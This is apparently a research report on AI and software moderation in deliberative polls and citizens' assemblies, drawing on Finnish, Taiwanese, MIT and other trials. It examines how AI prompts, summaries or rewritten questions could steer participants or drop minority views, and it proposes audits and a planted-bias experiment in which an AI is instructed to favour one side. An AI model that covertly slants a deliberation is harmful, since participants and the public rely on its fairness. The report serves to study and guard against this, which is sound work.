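Prompting groups to discuss neglected arguments can favour one side if the list of arguments is unbalanced. If a poll on library closures lists six arguments for closing branches and three against, and a group has discussed three on each side, all the remaining arguments favour closure, and so will every prompt that names one. The same tilt will tend to occur in every group. The software could also tilt a discussion with a balanced list if it were worse at recognising one side's arguments when people put them in their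 own words, because it would keep asking for points they had already made.

It is unclear how much a prompt that names a neglected argument would change anyone's mind. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,232 statements from a 2021 event with 116 groups on the platform. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it afterwards. Members who had said nothing on the topic did too, but to a lesser extent. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, but not when they introduced new points. Naming an argument in a prompt may therefore do little unless somebody argues for it. The study is observational, and the platform did not start naming arguments in its prompts until 2022, so the study can't measure the effect of those prompts directly.

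The platform's own records could show whether its prompts steer participants. The software randomly chooses the wording of each prompt and randomly skips some prompts, so some groups see more prompts for one side than others do. Researchers could check whether those groups moved further towards that side, but they would first have to confirm that participants had seen the prompts. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept the prompts off participants' screens while the logs recorded them as shown. About a dozen of the 54 larger events fall in that period. An auditor who relied on the logs would have studied the effect of messages that nobody read, so independent oversight needs evidence of what appeared on the screen as well as the logs.

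AI has had a more influential role outside the small groups since April 2025, when it began helping organisers reduce the groups' questions for the expert panel to a short slate. Organisers can use questions exactly as the groups submitted them or let the AI write new ones that each represent a cluster of similar questions. Using the submitted questions is safer, because an AI that rewrites a question can change what the experts address.

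### The Finnish citizens' parliament

The main trial took place in November 2023, when 671 people met to discuss four citizens' initiatives, which are petitions that the Finnish parliament considers if they gather 50,000 signatures. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024) report in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* that the organisers invited 30,000 people, of whom 2,333 volunteered, and drew a sample of volunteers that roughly matched the population. The organisers then randomly assigned participants to one of three settings: in person at a Helsinki hotel with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform.

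Everyone took part for one weekend, in groups of about ten. In all three settings, participants used the same information pack and put questions to expert panels, each with one neutral specialist, one supporter and one opponent. The same moderators worked online and in person, after four training sessions. They were to step in only if the conversation stalled, somebody dominated or stayed silent, or people became disrespectful.

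The two online settings are the most useful pair to compare when studying moderation, because neither involved travel, shared meals or a hotel. Comparing the two settings with human moderators shows the effect of meeting in person. In a separate British trial, the innovation charity Nesta randomly assigned 280 people to online or in-person workshops with the same team of human facilitators, and found no evidence that meeting in person was better.

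In Finland, average support on a scale from 0 to 10 rose from 5.5 to 6.2 for a trial of supervised drug consumption rooms and from 4.1 to 5.3 for legalising cannabis. Support fell from 7.3 to 6.1 for keeping fuel prices reasonable and from 6.1 to 4.9 for abolishing a vehicle tax on diesel. The share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 30 to 56 per cent.

These averages combine all three settings. Herne and Grönlund compare the settings in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* and report that opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised in each. They mention "slight differences" in the degree of change but conclude that the setting did not affect the outcome.

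If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two online settings would extend about 0.6 of a point either way. Human moderators could then have added half a point to the shift on drug consumption rooms, which was 0.7 in total, without the trial reliably detecting it. *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, an earlier abstract by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, listed equal opinion changes as a hypothesis. A test that finds no significant difference can't confirm that hypothesis. To do that, the researchers would need to name the largest difference they regard as harmless and show that the true one is smaller.

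People who left early could also distort the comparison. The platform recorded 266 people in its Finnish rooms, but the organisers' analysis covers 237. Some of the other 29 may be duplicate log-ins, but some probably started the discussion and never completed the final survey. If they left because they disliked the software or the way the discussion was going, the automated groups would look more like the others than they were.

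### Participants liked the software less

| | In person, human moderator | Online, human moderator | Online, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 | 234 | 237 |
| Very satisfied | 70% | 46% | 39% |
| Very or fairly satisfied | 95% | 93% | 83% |

Moving online accounted for the largest drop in the share of participants who were very satisfied, while replacing the human moderator accounted for most of the drop in overall satisfaction. Grönlund and colleagues also report that the software-run groups gave the lowest ratings on nearly every question about the experience, although their ratings were still high.

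*671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Lovio's article for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, which helped to organise the event, quotes Grönlund as saying that the setting did not seem to affect people's experience much. That is hard to square with a ten-point fall in satisfaction. Earlier comparisons were more favourable to the platform. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) found satisfaction similar to that at an in-person event on a comparable topic, and *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports ratings equal to or higher than those for human moderators. Both compared separate events with different participants. The Finnish figures are better evidence because the trial assigned participants to moderators at random.

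Judged by satisfaction ratings alone, the software appeared to change the deliberation a good deal, but the opinion surveys from the same trial suggest that it changed the result little or not at all.

### The trial in Nepal

A second trial, in May 2025, compared the platform with in-person discussion of agricultural policy in Nepal. The platform's records list 268 people in its rooms, for a single 90-minute session. They used an audio-only version with a different final stage, because technology was more of an obstacle in Nepal. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings "mostly hold", but give no figures.

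The fault hid the prompts during the trial, so the Nepalese groups had the queue, the agenda and the vetted arguments but no reminders of neglected points. Similar results would suggest that these basic features are enough to run a discussion, but would give no evidence on whether the prompts are neutral.

People connected with the platform wrote some of this research. Gelauff is an author of the Nepalese report, and Fishkin and his Stanford colleague Alice Siu, who helped design the platform, co-wrote the earlier Finnish abstract. Finnish universities led the trial there, and its published report includes the unflattering satisfaction figures, which is some reason to trust it. Still, a team with no stake in the platform should repeat the comparison.

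### What similar shifts can rule out

The Yale experiment showed that a human moderator who takes sides can change votes. The Stanford software can't nod, praise a speaker or return to a favourite point, so if the Finnish moderators had all leaned the same way, opinions in their groups should have moved differently from those in the software's groups. Any difference was slight, which suggests that moderators who follow strict rules don't push a poll far in one direction.

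Moderators who leaned in different directions would be harder to detect, because their effects would cancel out in the average. But they would make the human-moderated groups differ more from one another than the software-moderated groups did. The Finnish researchers could check this with their existing data.

The comparison also can't reveal a bias shared by all three settings. The information pack and the choice of experts were the same in each, so a bias in either would have moved every group alike. Lindell and colleagues correctly predicted that participants would become more progressive on average. Learning more about drugs and fuel might have caused that shift, but so might a biased information pack.

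Opinions can shift substantially without a talking moderator. For a US poll on climate and energy in 2021, *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* compares 962 people who deliberated on the platform with 661 who only answered the surveys. Those who deliberated changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. The poll had no groups with human moderators, so it doesn't show whether a human moderator would have moved opinions further.

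Another clue is whether people's order from least to most supportive changes. Kendall's tau, which measures this, stays at 1 if everyone's support rises by one point and falls when some people overtake others. In two large polls on the platform, Goyal and colleagues found a lower tau among participants than among people who only answered the surveys, on 97 per cent of the questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other. This counts against a uniform push on everyone, but it doesn't rule out steering, since a push that works only on some people also changes the order.

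### Why the result doesn't cover language models

The Finnish result applies to software that writes nothing during a discussion. Before the event began, the organisers could read every argument the platform might display. Organisers cannot do this with a language model, which composes its messages in response to what people say. The Stanford software also does not repeat participants' figures, unlike the AI facilitators in the charity experiment.

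The human moderators in the Finnish trial didn't summarise or draft either, so the trial can't show how an AI's summary compares with a person's. The result also doesn't support using an AI to draft recommendations, because the trial tested a different kind of system.

The same method could test such a system, though. Poll organisers could randomly assign some groups to a human moderator or the silent platform, and the rest to a language model. The silent platform would be the better baseline, because a difference between human-run and model-run groups could come from bias in either the human moderator or the model.

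Comparison groups suit large polls, or a series of assemblies that use the same software, much better than a single assembly, because small differences can be detected only with many groups. Suppose that, after allowing for people's initial opinions, average support varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points. A poll of 300 people in 30 groups of ten, with 15 groups on each side of the comparison, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 10 points. An assembly with seven tables could reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 points. Its members also usually change tables and talk over lunch, which would blur the comparison.

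### Forming a view before the AI speaks

Starting with a human-only phase lets members form their own views before the AI frames the question and leave a record to compare with whatever the AI writes later.

The evidence for the first purpose is indirect. In the Yale, charity and Habermas Machine experiments, people stated a view before the mediator influenced them, and many still changed their views. Stating a view first therefore doesn't fully prevent influence, but it may reduce it. These experiments can't show whether it does, because none included a comparison group that skipped that step.

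Most proposals for human-only phases also involve much more than a few minutes of private thought. Members who have argued about library closures for a day will have heard objections from people they know by name, and some will have defended a position aloud. That could make them harder to steer, but it could also commit them to a bad first idea that the AI might have helped them question.

A record works better for texts than for opinions, because members can see which of their proposals have disappeared from a text. If 29 members supported closures at the end of the human-only phase and 38 do after a day with the AI, the record shows nine more supporters, but further discussion without the AI might have had the same effect. Organisers would need comparison groups to tell the difference. A record would therefore help a deliberative poll, which measures opinions, less than an assembly.

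### A trial of human-only stages

One randomised experiment has come close to testing a human-only phase. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a study of about 400 Finnish university students in spring 2026. It varied whether students used AI to learn about the topic and, separately, whether they used it to integrate different viewpoints, so groups used AI at both stages, only for learning, only for integration, or at neither stage. The groups that used AI only for learning had to integrate the viewpoints themselves.

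The researchers measured knowledge, attitudes, trust and ratings of the outcome. Their abstract gives the design but no results. The design can show whether AI at either stage changes where opinions end up, and whether AI during learning alters the effect of AI later on. It includes no AI with a known lean, so it can't show how much steering a human-only stage prevents. The students also discussed the use of AI in higher education, so a good or bad experience with the tool could change their opinion directly, without any steering.

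A planted-bias test would avoid both problems. Groups of five could discuss library closures for two hours under one of three schedules:

| Schedule | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | AI | AI |
| Human-only phase first | No AI | AI |
| Human-only phase last | AI | No AI |

Under each schedule, half the groups would get a neutral AI and half would get one instructed to favour closures. Members would privately record their support before the discussion, after the first hour and at the end.

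The third schedule is needed because a human-only phase also halves the time the AI has to influence people. Suppose the AI's lean adds 12 points to support for closures when it is present throughout. If the lean adds 6 points under both of the other schedules, the human-only phase helps only by shortening exposure, and organisers could put it first or last. If the lean adds 3 points when the human-only phase comes first and 8 when it comes last, forming a view before the AI joins gives extra protection. The phase could instead work better at the end, where members would have an hour to question what the AI had told them.

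The researchers would need about 88 groups in each of the six conditions, or about 2,600 people in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the 12-point effect. This assumes that average support again varies between groups by 10 points. They could test the effect of the record in the same trial by showing a random half of the groups that started without AI their own list of proposals beside the AI's draft before the final vote, and showing the other half only the draft.

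The hour without AI needs moderation, and a human moderator might favour one side. The Stanford platform would be a good choice for that hour because organisers can replace its prompts with their own. They could remove the prompts that name an argument and keep only the speaking queue, the timer and a list that both sides have approved.

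## What real assemblies and polls have done

Since 2024, organisers have used AI in assemblies and polls to run small groups, summarise discussions and collect members' ideas, usually alongside human facilitators. Most of what is known about these events comes from the people who ran them, none of whom ran a parallel event without AI for comparison.

### Deschutes County

In autumn 2024, 30 residents of Deschutes County, Oregon, spent four and a half days working out how to prevent and end youth homelessness. The organisers, who included DemocracyNext and a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recorded every small-group discussion. Many assemblies stream their plenary sessions, but the only record of their small-group discussions is usually a facilitator's notes.

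AI's only reported use during the assembly was to summarise the first weekend's discussions, and on the second weekend delegates could read what their own group and the others had said, according to MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step* (2024). People facilitated every group. The delegates wrote the recommendations themselves, as the Deschutes Civic Assembly's *Key Recommendations* (2024) explains, and more than a dozen passed the 75 per cent threshold. The organisers promised to publish the rest in a later report.

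Delegates received the summaries just before choosing what to recommend, so an omission could have mattered as much as one in the budget assembly's overnight summaries. They also reviewed handwritten notes from the first weekend, which could have served as a check. The MIT group calls such notes imperfect, but because the AI didn't write them, they are useful for catching what it left out. It is unclear whether anyone compared the two or could correct the summaries.

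*Thanks for giving me hope* (2024) sets out the strict terms on which delegates agreed to the recording. Only two university laboratories may use the recordings, purely for research and with approval from an ethics board. The organisers need further consent before they share any highlights with the public. The paper does not report whether a delegate could refuse to be recorded and still take part.

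### The student assemblies at MIT

MIT's first student assembly brought together a dozen students to discuss rules for generative AI on campus. The second, in January 2025, used far more AI. Its 19 students discussed campus sustainability for three days. MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC hosts its second Tech-Enhanced Student Assembly* (2025) lists the tools: AI-made podcasts supplementing the readings, private online votes, an AI-compiled list of students' ideas, and a program called the Empty Chair. Researchers explained their plans for the recordings over coffee at a "data bar" and in a comic that accompanied the consent form. Each delegate also wore a brightly coloured microphone, a visible reminder of the recording.

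*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a one-hour session in which four groups of delegates prepared questions for a panel of experts. For the first half hour, an AI program only transcribed the discussion. The facilitators then used it to generate three characters to represent people missing from the discussion, such as the owner of a local small business, along with their objections and a question each might ask. The delegates decided what to use. They left out most of the AI's questions, but at least two groups put forward versions of its questions about the cost to small businesses.

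The AI therefore changed some of what the experts had to answer. Its effect on the final recommendations is unknown. All four groups used the program, so there was no comparison group to show what students would have asked without it. Delegates rated the activity highly, although one worried that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

Fulay and Roy published the prompts and named the model, GPT-4o, so readers can see some of the program's leanings. They instructed the model to include people who may not care about or believe in sustainability, to counterbalance the students who had signed up, most of whom were already keen on the subject. They also told it to keep its questions "relatively general", which probably explains why delegates found them too general. The prompts don't mention small businesses, so that choice came from the model.

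The delegates drafted their recommendations on paper, commented on each other's drafts and passed 16 of 29 with at least 80 per cent support. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, then looked for ideas that the recommendations had left out. OpenAI's o3-mini found 488 suggestions in the transcripts. The researchers examined the 100 least like any final recommendation and judged 13 to be distinct, practical proposals that the assembly had missed. An assembly can evidently lose good ideas even when people write every draft, so a fair test of AI drafting would also need to count the ideas lost under human drafting.

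It is unclear whether the delegates missed these 13 ideas or rejected them. The MIT centre reports that delegates received all the spoken ideas in writing and could leave them out or put them back. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave live reminders of forgotten ideas to future work and couldn't establish why the 13 disappeared. If the 13 were on the written list, the delegates chose not to restore them.

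The list depended on what the AI classified as a suggestion. Over three rounds, the researchers tightened the prompt to exclude questions, statements of fact and vague or unfinished remarks. When they read a sample of the transcripts, they found almost no missed suggestions. They also used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to compare versions of the prompt. Its published analysis includes a warning that the stricter version might miss suggestions people hadn't phrased as recommendations. If so, hesitant speakers' ideas would be the most likely to be left out.

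### Taiwan's same-day report

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held an online deliberation about how large platforms should deal with AI-generated falsehoods, including fake adverts. The ministry calls it an assembly, but it followed the deliberative polling model. It sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and 447 people took part in 44 groups on Stanford's platform. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, describes the software that ran the groups as "a glorified chess clock" in remarks archived on SayIt.

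After the discussions, a tool called Talk to the City used a language model to identify clusters of opinion, points of division and statements that might bridge them, according to SayIt's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024), a transcript of a meeting between British and Taiwanese officials. One of the Taiwanese officials called this "entirely automatic" and said it used to take senior researchers about a month. Participants in the discussions could correct the live transcript by interrupting, but no one at the meeting describes a similar chance to correct the clusters.

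Tang says the AI-assisted report was ready the same day, and that more than 85 per cent of participants then voted for the final package of policies. *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, the account by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes neither the AI report nor a vote on a package. It gives survey answers on separate proposals. Several of these ended near 85 per cent, but most of those had started higher.

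| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Government should impose heavy fines for harmful uses of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

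Agreement on these proposals existed before deliberation, and discussion weakened it. Agreement on disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points, by far the largest drop. All 44 groups used the same software, so, as with the South Korean poll, nobody can say how much of the drop it caused.

By 9 May, according to the Taiwanese officials, three of the suggestions were in an anti-fraud bill before parliament. Checking whether the AI's report had represented the groups fairly would require the transcripts, the prompt and the exact wording of the package. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs came closer to allowing such a check with its 2023 workshops on AI. According to its *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, an outside body, the AI Objectives Institute, built a visual report from the event's open data. With open data, a second group can produce a competing report.

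### Correcting the AI at the table

*Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) describes how the 2026 assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette used Dembrane, a Dutch program that transcribes and analyses conversations, on a phone in the middle of each table. At the end of each discussion, members and their facilitator reviewed the analysis and corrected any errors. Members could also pause the recording to speak off the record.

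This is an amendment round held while memories are fresh and in front of the people who spoke. But Dembrane does not identify speakers, which protects members but prevents anyone from using the transcript to count how many people held a view. After the first session, the facilitators also grouped members by language, so members often depended on a translated analysis to learn what other tables had discussed. They could correct their own table's text but could not easily judge a translation of another table's.

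Dembrane's co-founder monitored the system during the sessions, next to the lead facilitator. This was sensible technical support but not independent oversight. According to the operator's account, *Recommendations & final report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026), the University of Luxembourg evaluated the assembly independently. The city's administration commented on the draft recommendations before the final vote, but members could reject its advice. They voted by saying whether they agreed, had minor concerns or seriously objected.

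A client can introduce a slant by accident, as a Ukrainian organiser did when testing the same program. Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) reports that the organisers' own prompts led Dembrane to favour majority opinions, "while minority voices got lost". They concluded that minority views need a separate instruction. They also found that some participants didn't trust the AI with their data despite its security certificates, and that the monthly subscription was expensive for Ukrainian civil society groups even with a discount.

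Chwalisz and colleagues, one of whom co-founded Dembrane, report that some practitioners notice an "instant lacklustreness" when AI takes over making sense of a discussion. If members lose interest in the text, they will check it less carefully, which would weaken the correction step.

Checking can also fail because the AI's version sounds better than what the person meant. In some deliberations in Japan, members hear an expert, work on their own with a reflection tool that Shutaro Aoyama helped build, then review everyone's results together on a screen at their table. Aoyama warns of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which the software turns half-formed thoughts into a coherent position and people accept it as their own.

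### Two British trials

In the London borough of Camden, the think tank Demos ran an online deliberation on adult social care with 41 residents chosen at random from a larger group who had already taken part. Trained facilitators led some discussions, and residents ran others themselves, with software that nudged anyone who hadn't spoken. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that 83 to 93 per cent felt able to share their views in the self-run discussions. Yet some groups at first sat in silence, and one participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word". Several found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. Demos has not reported whether opinions moved differently in the two kinds of discussion, which would be more useful for detecting steering.

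The other trial, with a community group in Kirklees in the north of England, used an AI assistant that answered questions. The University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) names the model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and describes the four kinds of documents behind its answers: scientific, national, regional and council. Experts tested the assistant and the researchers fixed the problems they found before residents used it. Anyone can download this model, so an outsider who had the documents and the prompt could check the assistant by asking it the same questions. This is harder with a commercial model that the supplier can change or withdraw.

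### The safeguards in use

In the table, "not reported" means that the organisers don't describe the safeguard. They may have used it without mentioning it.

| Safeguard | Deschutes, 2024 | MIT, 2025 | Taiwan, 2024 | Esch, 2026 | Camden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only phase | Used | Used | Not reported | Not reported | Partly used |
| Quote grounding | Not reported | Partly used | Not reported | Partly used | Not reported |
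| Veto and amendment | Not reported | Used | Partly used | Used | Not reported |
| Rival drafts | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prompt disclosure | Not reported | Partly used | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Independent oversight | Not reported | Not reported | Partly used | Partly used | Not reported |

Human-only phases mostly came from organisers' normal practice. Delegates in Oregon and at MIT wrote their own recommendations, as assembly members usually do, and this probably protected them more than any safeguard the organisers added for the AI. The lack of a veto in Oregon is also less serious because the AI drafted no recommendations for delegates to reject, only summaries for them to correct.

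Neither the Esch nor the MIT process required a quote for every claim, but facilitators in Esch could go back to the transcripts, and MIT's sustainability office received a web portal with delegates' key quotes.

No organiser reported showing members competing AI-written texts, although the French end-of-life convention had let members choose between texts written by people. Taiwan's automated report would have been a good place to try this. If software can analyse 44 groups in a day, it can do so twice with different models or instructions, and participants could compare the results before voting.

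Taiwan's entry for oversight refers to seven scholars who advised on the briefing materials and suggested experts, but whose role did not include supervising the software. In Esch, the evaluators came from outside the operator and the supplier, but their university was a partner in the project, and no one reports that the evaluators could stop or change anything.

### Prompts, privacy and outside inspection

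Among these organisers, the MIT researchers disclosed the most, including model names and full prompts for two of their tools. They published these in papers after the assembly had finished, too late for delegates to object, although the facilitators had explained the Empty Chair's purpose before using it. Kirklees named its model, and Bridge described the flaw in its prompts. The organisers' accounts of Oregon, Taiwan's AI report, Esch and Camden include the names of some tools but not their instructions.

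Privacy protections make outside inspection harder. The ethics rules that protected the MIT students also forbid the researchers to release the full transcripts, so outsiders can read the prompts but can't rerun them on the discussions. In Oregon, only the two laboratories may use the recordings, and both belong to universities that helped run the assembly. Organisers could keep these protections and still allow a check by asking members to consent to one outside auditor bound by the same confidentiality terms as the researchers.

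The MIT recordings show what such an auditor could do. On day two the students provisionally passed a recommendation to divest the university's endowment from fossil fuels. It failed on day three, when seven delegates withdrew their support, leaving at most 12 of 19 in favor. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used o3-mini to collect everything one of the seven had said about divestment. The delegate had changed position after an expert explained that fossil fuels were a tiny part of the endowment. Of the other six, three said their opinion had changed and three said the assembly's central question had affected their vote.

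An auditor could look in the same way for votes that changed after a message or summary from an AI. Such a change would only be a lead, because the member might have changed position anyway. The method also works best for members who explain themselves aloud, and a member influenced by the order of a list may never mention it.

### What a single case can establish

These events are good evidence that some safeguards are practical. Members in Esch corrected AI analyses at the end of ordinary table discussions, and students at MIT dealt sensibly with AI-written questions. The complaints are useful too, since they came from people using the tools and were often about problems an organiser could fix.

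No organiser has published the cost of any individual safeguard, such as the staff time for the correction step in Esch. The MIT centre says AI cut one analysis from what might have been months to four weeks, but also that its team worked "around the clock" during the event. Camden's deliberation is part of a €1 million programme that covers much more than AI moderation.

Neither these cases nor the record of the French guarantors can show whether the conclusions would have been different without a safeguard, because no organiser ran a comparison. Even a log of every correction in Esch would show only how often the AI was wrong and which side its errors favoured. It would still be worth publishing, because errors that consistently favour one side are a warning sign.

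Organisers could build small comparisons into assemblies they already plan to run. In Oregon, half of the groups could have started the second weekend from the handwritten notes and half from the AI summaries, with all the notes and summaries available to everyone before the final vote. One assembly is too small to detect much, but organisers could pool the results from 20 or 30 that used the same split.
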